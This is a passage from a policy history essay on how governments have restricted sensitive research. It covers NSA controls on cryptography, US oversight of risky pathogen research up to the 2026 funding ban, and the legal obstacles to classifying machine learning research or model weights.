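The government could also use the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets officials order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied to patent an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the device secret and told him he could face two years in prison for revealing how it worked. The office gave no reasons and no end date. Carl Nicolai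 and other engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell.

Both groups protested publicly, and the newspapers took up their cases. Officials withdrew the order against Davida in June 1978 and the one against the Seattle engineers in October. The orders were also weak in practice because they reached only people who applied for patents. The Patent Office had no chance to object if a researcher published a paper without applying for one.

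The NSA also tried to influence research grants. In 1975 it claimed that only it could fund cryptography, but lawyers at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's basic research, found no basis for this. In 1977 the NSF agreed to show the NSA proposals on codes but kept the final decision. Reviewing proposals gave the NSA little protection against discoveries that the applicants hadn't made yet. It had already read the proposal for the work that led to RSA and returned it without comment, because the wording was too general for anyone to foresee the result.

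In 1980 the NSA objected to new proposals by Adleman and Rivest and offered to discuss funding them itself. Adleman feared that the agency would then classify his work. The NSF funded him that December but required him to report any results that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days for a review. MIT objected to this requirement's wording, and Rivest got a grant only after the university and the NSF agreed on new wording in September 1981.

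Control over money gave the government less power over cryptographers than over nuclear physicists, because a cryptographer mainly needs time. Davida or Hellman could have carried on without a grant. The NSA may have had more influence over military funders. It got the Navy's research office to promise to consult it on future cryptography grants. Corrigan-Gibbs points out that the effect is hard to judge, because agencies often don't explain why they reject a proposal.

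### Inman's voluntary review

Inman had become director of the NSA just as Meyer sent the letter. He first asked the agency's lawyers to draft a law. It would have let a new board block sensitive research on codes for up to five years, and people who published anyway could have gone to prison for up to five years. Congress and the Carter administration wanted less military control over trade and universities, and the bill failed.

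Inman also met his critics. At Berkeley he spent an hour in what he called "a dialogue of the deaf", until a vice chancellor asked the professors to suppose that Inman was telling the truth. They then began to discuss compromises. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director and asked for a wider discussion between the agency and universities.

The American Council on Education set up a study group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's top lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review and in 1981 proposed that authors voluntarily send the NSA a paper when they submitted it to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or a delay and would explain why as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could still ignore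 the committee's conclusion.

Hellman voted for the voluntary review scheme, but Davida voted against it. He thought nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, and that the scheme might be a first step towards compulsory review. Review has not become compulsory so far, although the NSA threatened to use tougher laws when some authors didn't cooperate.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. Pierce wrote in 1984 that researchers had largely ignored the review scheme. That seems exaggerated, because Wallerstein estimated that the field published fewer than 100 papers a year. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said that the agency approved about 93% of the papers it saw. The National Research Council found in 1996 that the scheme was still running and had apparently done no lasting harm to academic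 research. Inman, however, later recalled that it fell apart after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied.

The scheme worked partly because the field was small. A few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, dealt with an agency that understood their papers, and the scheme required little of them. The NSA worried that a truly important paper would be published, especially since journals and the agency received papers at the same time. The scheme could not have stopped such a paper if its author had refused to withdraw it. The NSA's 2026 requests to AI companies have the same weakness.

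A leak exposed this weakness in 1989. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had written a paper on fast encryption that could run on ordinary computers. Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish, but the NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper. One of Merkle's reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network. Merkle disagreed with what Gilmore had done (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*), but nobody could get the paper back.

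### The export rules of the 1990s

By then the NSA had largely stopped trying to control academic papers, but it still influenced which products could be exported. An American company that wanted to sell encryption abroad usually needed a licence from the State Department, which asked the NSA for advice. In the mid-1990s most encryption software with a key of more than 40 bits still counted as a weapon. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, 65,536 times fewer than there are DES keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 ordinary workstations.

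*The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) reproduces a June 1992 letter in which the NSA told a Houston newspaper that it approved more than 90% of the encryption licences referred to it. This figure probably makes the rules sound gentler than they were, because a company that expected a refusal could weaken its product first or not apply at all. Netscape, for example, made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and a weaker one with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

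The government also tried to ensure that it could decrypt communications inside the country. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls with a secret NSA method. The government would hold copies of the keys so that police could listen with legal authority. Nearly everyone who sent official comments opposed the chip. The government made it a voluntary standard anyway in February 1994, but few people bought phones that used it. Later in 1994 Matt Blaze showed how users could keep Clipper's encryption while preventing police from decrypting their calls.

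Meanwhile, strong encryption was spreading as free software. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote PGP, an email encryption program. He gave it to friends, who put it online, and it soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years but dropped the case in January 1996. In 1995, MIT Press had printed the whole program as a book, because the export rules didn't apply to books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and turned it back into software.

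### Bernstein, Junger and the question of code as speech

The rule about books was hard to defend. In 1994 the State Department let Phil Karn, an engineer, export a textbook on cryptography but not a disk containing the programs printed in it. Karn sued and lost in 1996, when a judge in Washington deferred to the government.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence as an arms exporter. Bernstein sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. She then ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because officials could refuse a licence without clear standards or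 quick court review.

In May 1999 an appeals court agreed with her by two votes to one, but it withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the larger panel could hear it, and the panel never ruled.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. A judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people mostly use such programs to do something, not to express ideas. In April 2000 a federal appeals court disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

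Neither case produced a final appeals ruling against the controls, and the Supreme Court never heard either one, though people often say they freed encryption. But the cases made the controls risky to defend, because a loss before the larger panel in Bernstein's case might have ended the government's power to license encryption software.

The government loosened its export controls on encryption in two steps. In late 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's control. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that gave the police access to keys. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after one technical review, and let people put source code online if they told the government where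 to find it.

### Why the controls gave way

Commercial demand best explains the changes to the export rules. In 1977 few companies wanted encryption, and Inman had thought the only buyers outside governments were drug dealers. Twenty years later people were typing credit card numbers into websites. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) describes how Microsoft and other companies pushed the NSA into arguing its case in public. At that time the NSA and the FBI wanted to keep the export limits, but by the end of the decade the NSA supported loosening them. The agency also had to protect American communications, which weak commercial products made harder.

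Foreign competition made the companies' argument much stronger. The NSA's history cites a 1994 count of 1,952 encryption products from 33 countries. Customers who couldn't buy a good American product could often find a foreign one. In October 2000 the US government itself chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, to replace DES.

Published encryption code had less effect than its fame suggests. Zimmermann's program was available around the world from 1991, but most people used the encryption that came with their computers, which export rules kept weak for another nine years. Free code mainly helped people who were determined to use it, including the criminals and foreign agents whom officials worried about most. Because those people could already get strong encryption, it was harder to justify keeping everyone else's weak.

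The law and the researchers' own behaviour seem more important in explaining why academic research had become open by about 1980, before there was much of a market. The government had no statute that clearly covered the researchers' papers, and its lawyers doubted that the arms rules could. Hellman and his students went ahead before they knew this, and if they had held back, others might have too.

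Unlike the physicists of 1940, the cryptographers had no particular enemy in mind, and many thought publishing made people safer. Hellman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that he had made his decision in the heat of the argument, listening to his ego instead of asking what was right.

### What the controls achieved

The controls helped the NSA for a time. DES had a shorter key than its designers planned, and for most of the 1990s many foreign customers of American companies used encryption that a government could break. Lotus, for example, sold an office program abroad with 64-bit keys but gave the NSA a way to recover 24 of the bits, so the agency had to break only the remaining 40. Swedish officials were among the users who learned of this in 1997.

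The controls probably also held back American companies. Davida complained in 1989 that the United States led the world in cryptographic research but had no products. The government's share of the blame for this delay is unclear, because customers were slow to want encryption. Inman recalled that foreign governments and companies adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had feared, which also limited the damage to eavesdropping. Looking back, he said he would have worried less about protecting the NSA's access and more about how quickly companies could get good encryption, thinking of thefts such as that of design data for the F-35 fighter jet.

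Software makers left the weak export option in their programs after the US export rules that had required it were lifted. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using it. By then, breaking one of the export-strength RSA keys cost about $100 in rented computing.

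## Why was risky biology restricted but not classified?

An experimental virus can escape from a laboratory and infect people, whereas a cryptography paper is risky only if someone reads it. Biologists have therefore worried about accidents at least as much as about enemies. Secrecy doesn't prevent accidents, and it can make one worse if local doctors don't know what they are treating. Since the 1970s, scientists and governments have mostly tried to control which experiments people do and how safely they do them, while leaving nearly all the results public.

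The United States also had fewer weapons secrets to protect in biology than in nuclear physics. President Nixon ended the country's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and an international ban on such weapons took effect in March 1975. A month earlier, biologists had met in California to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA research.

### The Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA techniques join DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in some animals into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria got out, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on those that used DNA from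 animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and the group postponed the most dangerous experiments. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and the rules restricted experiments but not publication.

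The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this advice into guidelines in 1976. NIH couldn't make laws, but it could attach conditions to its grants. The guidelines are still "a term and condition of award" (NIH, 2026), so they bind only institutions that take NIH money. Congress considered several bills in 1977 to cover everyone else but passed none. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote its own rules, which applied to companies as well as to Harvard and MIT.

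As far as anyone knows, academic laboratories respected the pause. It lasted only seven months, and the few groups that could do the experiments mostly depended on the same funders and journals. The guidelines also worked fairly well, because professors were reluctant to risk losing a grant. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, and NIH began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s. The precautions may have helped, but the early fears were probably exaggerated.

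The Soviet Union, meanwhile, was secretly building an enormous biological weapons programme despite having signed the weapons ban. An agreement among academic biologists could not have stopped it.

In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards, including unmodified pathogens (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The policy would still apply only to institutions with NIH funding.

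### Mousepox and the seven experiments of concern

In early 2001 a team in Canberra led by Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw reported that their altered mousepox virus had killed mice that normally survive the disease, including about half of those they had vaccinated. They had been trying to control plagues of mice with a virus that would make the animals infertile. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and readers wondered whether someone could defeat the smallpox vaccine in a similar way.

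The researchers had consulted Australian officials before publishing. Their defenders said that vaccine scientists needed to know the result, and that there were already hints of it in earlier papers. Critics thought the paper gave weapons makers an idea they might have missed. The argument became more urgent that autumn, when someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people.

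A committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, then tried to define which research deserved extra care. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, listed seven kinds of experiment that experts should discuss before anyone began them. The committee wanted scientists to do most of this review themselves, through the safety committees that universities had set up after Asilomar.

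The list has lasted, with some changes. In July 2026 the US government stopped funding research that could seriously harm society and has any of seven effects similar to those on the list.

| Fink committee, 2004: discuss first | US government, 2026: no funding |
|---|---|
| Makes a vaccine ineffective | Weakens immunity or a vaccine's protection |
| Makes a pathogen resist useful drugs | Makes it resist useful drugs or evade detection |
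| Makes a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe dangerous | Makes its effects more harmful |
| Makes it spread more easily | Makes it hardier or easier to spread |
| Lets it infect new species | Changes the species or tissues it infects |
| Helps it escape diagnosis or detection | Included above, with drug resistance |
| Helps turn it into a weapon | No direct equivalent |
| Not listed | Makes people, animals or plants more susceptible |
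| Not listed | Creates or rebuilds an extinct or eradicated pathogen |

The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004 on the Fink committee's advice. Its outside experts could recommend against publishing a paper, but they couldn't block it. In 2005 the board supported publishing research on the 1918 influenza virus, which government scientists had rebuilt.

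### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu first infected people in 1997. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Mild cases often go uncounted, so the virus probably killed a smaller share of the people it infected than these figures suggest. Nearly all patients had caught it from poultry. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily between people, and governments needed some idea of the odds to decide how much to spend preparing for that.

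NIH funded two groups to investigate whether an H5N1 virus could become transmissible between mammals, one under Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other under Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both used ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do, and each produced a virus that travelled through the air between ferrets in separate cages.

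Some of the findings were reassuring. Kawaoka's virus killed none of the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's virus spread less easily than seasonal flu, and ferrets that had already been exposed to seasonal flu were protected. But Fouchier had described his virus in alarming terms at a conference in September 2011, and the public learned these details only later.

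Kawaoka submitted his paper to *Nature*, in London, and Fouchier submitted his to *Science*, in Washington. NSABB reviewed both that autumn. In December it asked the authors and journals to publish the general findings but remove details that would let others repeat the work. MDedge reports that the methods sections worried the board most. The US health department relayed the request, and the journals were willing to consider it if the government found a way to get the missing details to scientists who needed them.

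On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. It lasted a year, until 40 leading researchers declared it over in January 2013, as CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research* reported. The pause seems to have held, probably because, as in 1974, few laboratories could do the work. The scientists could also end it whenever they chose, so they gave up little more than time.

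### Why the board changed its mind

In February 2012 WHO convened a small group, many of them flu researchers, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The authors then presented new data and revised their papers, and NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision.

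NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority now thought that neither paper would help anyone do harm in the near future, because the mutations didn't seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Publication might also help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. And countries that were supposed to share virus samples might stop cooperating if the United States appeared to be withholding useful results.

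The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data showed that his virus did spread through the air and might be as dangerous as the original strain. They also expected little immediate benefit, since the countries where H5N1 was circulating couldn't spot a new strain quickly enough to act on it. Watching for these mutations might even distract them from others that mattered more.

The two sides disagreed mainly about what the virus could do, so members could reasonably change their votes when they saw more data. But the board had no rule for judging the next paper. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

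The US health secretary accepted the recommendations in April, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May.

Dutch officials said that European export controls applied to Fouchier's manuscript and that he needed a licence to send it to *Science*. He objected that this was censorship, but applied. The Dutch government, the only authority with a legal power to stop either paper, granted the licence within days, and *Science* published the paper on 22 June. Fouchier's employer challenged the licence requirement in court. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed the licence, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question.

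### Why officials couldn't share the details privately

NSABB's first plan depended on giving the missing details to approved readers. The board still wanted such a system in March 2012, but nobody had managed to build one, partly because of the law. American export rules exempt basic research that its authors are free to publish. If the government restricted the papers, they might lose that exemption, and the authors could need licences to send the details abroad. Anyone could also request unclassified papers in the government's files under freedom of information law.

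Choosing who could read the details was just as hard. The people with the best reason to see the mutations were health officials, vets and virologists in countries with infected poultry, such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt. Enough of them would have needed the details for sharing to be useful that the details could not have stayed secret. Meta had much the same problem in 2023, when it tried to share its first Llama model only with researchers.

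Classification would have made this worse, because most of those people could never get an American security clearance. It was also legally doubtful, because most basic research was exempt and one of the laboratories was Dutch. Yet under NSDD-189, a 1985 directive, classification was the only approved way to restrict the results of government-funded basic research. Officials could therefore try to classify the papers, which would have defeated their purpose, or ask the authors to restrict them voluntarily.

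It was also late to keep the work secret, because Fouchier had already spoken at a conference, and the authors' colleagues, the journals' reviewers and the board had all read the manuscripts. NSABB concluded that institutions should look for such risks before an experiment begins, not when a paper is ready. Reviewers at AI conferences later had the same difficulty with papers that were already online.

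### Rules attached to the money

The government followed that advice and used its grants to oversee risky research. On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, officials issued a policy that required agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins.

| Rule | Dates | Effect on federally funded research |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policy | From March 2012 | Agencies review work on 15 pathogens and toxins |
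| Funding pause | October 2014 to December 2017 | No new money for some flu, SARS and MERS experiments |
| Review framework | December 2017 to May 2025 | A health department committee reviews work that could create a pandemic pathogen |
| 2024 policy | May 2025 to July 2026 | Universities and agencies review many more pathogens and experiments |
| Executive order | From May 2025 | Agencies suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research |
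| Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Issued July 2026 | No money for experiments with any of seven dangerous effects |

Accidents prompted the 2014 pause. That June a government laboratory in Atlanta may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and in July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on NIH's campus. If careful laboratories could make such mistakes, they might also release an enhanced flu virus.

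Experts couldn't agree on how likely that was. In a 2014 article, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby used past accident records to estimate the risk from one laboratory working on such a virus for one year:

expected deaths = chance of starting a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that a laboratory doing this work would cause a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% a year. At the low end, with a pandemic that killed 20 million people, that means 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory each year. Their highest estimate was 1.4 million. Fouchier replied that his laboratory had far better safeguards than average, and calculated that it would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Both sides multiplied small probabilities that nobody had measured well, so neither figure deserves much confidence. But even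 if Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate was a hundred times too high, that would still leave 14,000 expected deaths per laboratory each year, which is a lot to accept for research of uncertain benefit.

The pause stopped about 20 projects at first, though NIH soon let several continue. The committee that replaced it in 2017 reviewed only three projects in its first four years. It approved new work by Kawaoka and Fouchier, and the public found out only when a journalist at *Science* reported it in 2019. Outsiders could read the resulting papers, but the health department didn't publish the committee's reasons or its members' names.

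NIH also decided which projects the committee saw. It had funded research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, through the American non-profit EcoHealth Alliance, without sending it for this review. The system relied on researchers to report worrying results, and in October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that an altered virus had made mice sicker than expected. The viruses in that experiment were too distantly related to the one behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic, whose origin scientists still dispute.

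The pandemic exposed another weakness in the 2017 rules, which focused on pathogens that were both very contagious and very deadly. The COVID-19 virus kills only a small share of the people it infects. In January 2023 NSABB proposed covering a broader set of viruses (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). The government's May 2024 policy did so, though it was narrower than an earlier draft, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch, a critic of the earlier rules, gave the new policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public still wouldn't get detailed information about risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

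### From review to prohibition

Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump told officials in an executive order to replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The deadline passed with no new policy, and Reason (2025) found signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

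NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it's unlikely to cause the next pandemic. Officials seem to have stopped some fairly safe research because they hadn't yet clearly defined which research was dangerous.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026. Earlier rules mostly required a review, while this one forbids federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of the seven effects, if it could also seriously harm society. A single independent board will examine borderline proposals. Researchers who find that their work may fall under the ban must stop and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules, and their universities, can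 lose their federal grants and be barred from new life sciences grants for up to five years.

Even this policy leaves publication mostly to scientists and editors. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for some manuscripts, and a grant may require precautions with sensitive information, but scientists face no general requirement to get the government's permission to publish. It also exempts purely computational research, such as designing a new pathogen on a computer, unless a foreign institution or person of concern is involved.

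Scientists disagree about whether the policy goes too far. A researcher must judge what an experiment might produce and how much it might harm society, and two honest people could easily disagree. Lipsitch thought officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that he would rather spend money on safer buildings and training.

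The new system wasn't fully working by mid-November. NIH said in July that the suspended projects would stay paused until it issued its own requirements (*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still told researchers to watch for that guidance.

### Private and foreign laboratories

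A funding rule can't directly stop research paid for with other money. In 2022 scientists at Boston University tested an altered COVID-19 virus on mice, and NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself. The Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) points out that the altered virus was less lethal to mice than the original, but nobody had been sure of that beforehand.

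The 2026 policy partly closes this gap. Universities that take federal money for life sciences must report dangerous experiments even when someone else pays for them. Companies and institutes with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and officials acknowledge that Congress would have to pass a law to stop all such work.

Since the 2001 anthrax attacks, anyone in the United States who keeps pathogens on a list of dangerous ones, including private laboratories, has had to register with the government and pass security checks. Congress restricted who could hold anthrax or Ebola, but not who could read about them. This is closer to how it treats uranium than to how it treats nuclear weapon designs. However, a list of known pathogens doesn't easily cover a new one made in a laboratory.

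Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which gives governments another place to check. On 5 November 2026 the White House told people with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The rule takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* praises the rule's checks and penalties but notes that a company serving only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills before Congress would cover the whole American market.

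American rules have even less influence abroad. In May 2013 researchers in Harbin, China, reported making bird flu viruses that spread between guinea pigs. Their funding was Chinese, so Washington could not have withheld it. Pannu, Palmer and colleagues note in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (2022) that many countries still lack the institutions to oversee this kind of work. The 2026 policy bans American funding for life sciences research in countries of concern. That prevents another arrangement like the one in Wuhan, but it also stops NIH from using grants to demand better safety in those countries.

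### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knew how to make. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely from the opposite forms.

Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror microbe. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it either. If it found enough food, it could spread through soil, water, plants and animals with little to stop it. The scientists thought building one was at least ten years away. In *Science*, they urged researchers not to build one without strong evidence that it would be safe, and funders not to pay for such work. They supported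 continued work on single mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs.

Some researchers had something to lose by stopping. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her work towards a mirror cell. But the field was tiny, no company was selling anything that depended on a mirror bacterium, and the useful part of the research could continue. Fouchier and Kawaoka, by contrast, had finished their experiments and written their papers before anyone asked them to hold back.

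The scientists also explained the danger publicly, in a technical report of about 300 pages. A secret warning would not have reached biologists who were doing the early work without realising what it could lead to, although a public one might give someone the idea of doing harm. Szilard faced the same difficulty in 1939, when he could warn other physicists about a chain reaction only by telling them he thought one was possible.

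The appeal has influenced policy. The July 2026 rules bar federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Researchers lose little by this while nobody can make one. As of September, no government had passed a law against creating them, according to Huxiu, and scientists were still divided over a ban.

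## Why has no government classified machine learning, and what has it restricted instead?

US officials can stop much risky biology research by refusing to fund it. Frontier labs raise their own money, so the government would need a law that covers private research. As of 8 December 2026, it has not used such a law to classify machine learning, and no other government appears to have classified the whole field. Armies and spy agencies do classify how they use machine learning. The US government has restricted the chips that models run on, written and then dropped a rule on model weights, and recently made private requests to companies.

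### What US secrecy rules can reach

Under Executive Order 13526, the general US rule on classification, officials can classify a new way of training models if the Pentagon paid a company to develop it, but not if the company used its investors' money. If the company tells the NSA about its discovery, the agency can classify its own report, but probably not the company's notes. The order also forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition.

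The government has much more power over people who accept a security clearance. They sign an agreement never to reveal classified information, and many must let officials review what they write. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, hand over his earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government didn't claim in court that the book contained secrets. If AI researchers had to hold clearances, officials could control some of their writing by contract, which is much easier to defend than a ban.

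NSDD-189, the directive that limited officials' choices over the bird flu papers, also protects university research on AI. Under it, officials can restrict federally funded fundamental research only if they classify it or a statute allows the restriction. Before President Reagan issued the directive in 1985, officials had worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology on campuses, but a National Academies panel found in 1982 that very little of the leakage came from open scientific communication.

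The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A university paper on a new kind of neural network easily fits this definition, but a frontier lab's secret training method doesn't, because the directive contrasts fundamental research with proprietary work. By keeping their research secret, the companies have given up one of the better arguments against restricting it.

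Export rules favour publication because they generally don't apply to information that anyone can get. A company might therefore need a licence to share a model's weights privately with a partner in Beijing, but not to post them online for anyone to download. Most countries that are large exporters of advanced technology have similar exemptions because they belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement that excludes public information and basic research.

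The Invention Secrecy Act, which officials used against George Davida's encryption device, still applies only to patent applicants. About 6,000 secrecy orders have been in force in recent years, most of them renewals of old ones. Companies can avoid such an order by keeping a method as a trade secret. Google did apply for a patent on the transformer, but only a few weeks before it posted the paper. Hardly anyone at Google foresaw that a translation method would matter to national security, and an official would have had to foresee it within those weeks.

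The president also has emergency powers over foreign transactions, but since 1988 Congress has exempted "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

### Would the courts accept a secrecy law for AI?

Congress could fill these gaps with a law like the one it passed for nuclear weapons in 1946. The main obstacle would be the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine one possible law that would let officials classify AI research and another that would require companies to get approval before they train or release certain models. They consider both sound policies but expect classification to have much more trouble in court.

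Mark and Scher argue that algorithms probably count as speech, since people write them down to explain ideas to each other, but that model weights probably don't. They rely partly on the appeals court's withdrawn decision in Daniel Bernstein's case, which protected source code but not object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. Weights are even harder to read than object code, so a court that followed this reasoning could let the government restrict a model's release while protecting a paper about it.

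Some researchers study weights to find out how models work, and they publish weights so that colleagues can check their results. A court might therefore accept that weights communicate something, but the government might still be able to regulate them. In 2001 another appeals court held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, even as object code, and still upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

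Officials who classified a researcher's unpublished findings would impose what Mark and Scher call a classic prior restraint. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. Academic research has strong protection, while a company's research might count as a less protected kind of speech.

Most machine learning papers would be very hard to ban under this test. Suppose a paper shows how to train a model with half the computing power. It could help a hostile government, but only after that government's engineers had spent months and a great deal of money using it, and it would help hospitals and honest companies in the same way. A judge might well consider that threat serious but hardly immediate. The government would have a better case against a paper with working instructions for breaking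 a code that banks use. But in 1979 a judge briefly stopped *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, so courts may make exceptions when they fear a grave enough harm.

Requiring approval before a model is released looks legally safer. Mark and Scher think that even if models are protected speech, courts would probably treat a licensing system as an administrative restraint, which courts can accept if it has proper safeguards. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court said that a film licensing board had to decide quickly and that the distributor had to get a prompt hearing in court. An agency testing AI models could follow similar rules, although testing a model thoroughly might take longer than reviewing a film.

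Any such system would also need new legislation. The Supreme Court now expects Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides a question of great economic or political importance, so officials couldn't easily apply an old law to all of AI. Mark and Scher worry that even with a new law, agencies would write rules too slowly for a field that changes every few months.

They want more control over AI. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has kept much of its research private since 2018 and supported this project. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, MIRI's page on the work, Mark (2025) describes it as a starting point outside the group's usual expertise. But the paper's main conclusion, that papers have more protection than products, agrees with what government lawyers told the White House about cryptography in 1978.

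### Nuclear secrets inside a model

One existing law may already make some AI systems secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, restricted data is secret no matter who produces it or how. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post for Princeton's technology policy centre, Zhang and Henderson argue that if a chatbot combined public facts into a workable bomb design, its answer might be restricted data even if nobody had given the model a secret document.

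Zhang and Henderson distinguish between open and closed models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the dangerous answers would be secret. Nobody can reliably filter an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. If users could get a bomb design out of it, the weights might be secret from the moment training put the design in them. Zhang and Henderson suggest that this might apply only to the weights that hold the nuclear knowledge. In practice, models store what they learn across many weights, so officials would probably have to treat the whole file as secret.

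AI companies often warn that future models could help people build weapons. Prosecutors could quote those warnings to argue that a company had "reason to believe" its model's nuclear secrets would be used to injure the United States. Lawyers might then advise AI companies to warn the public less.

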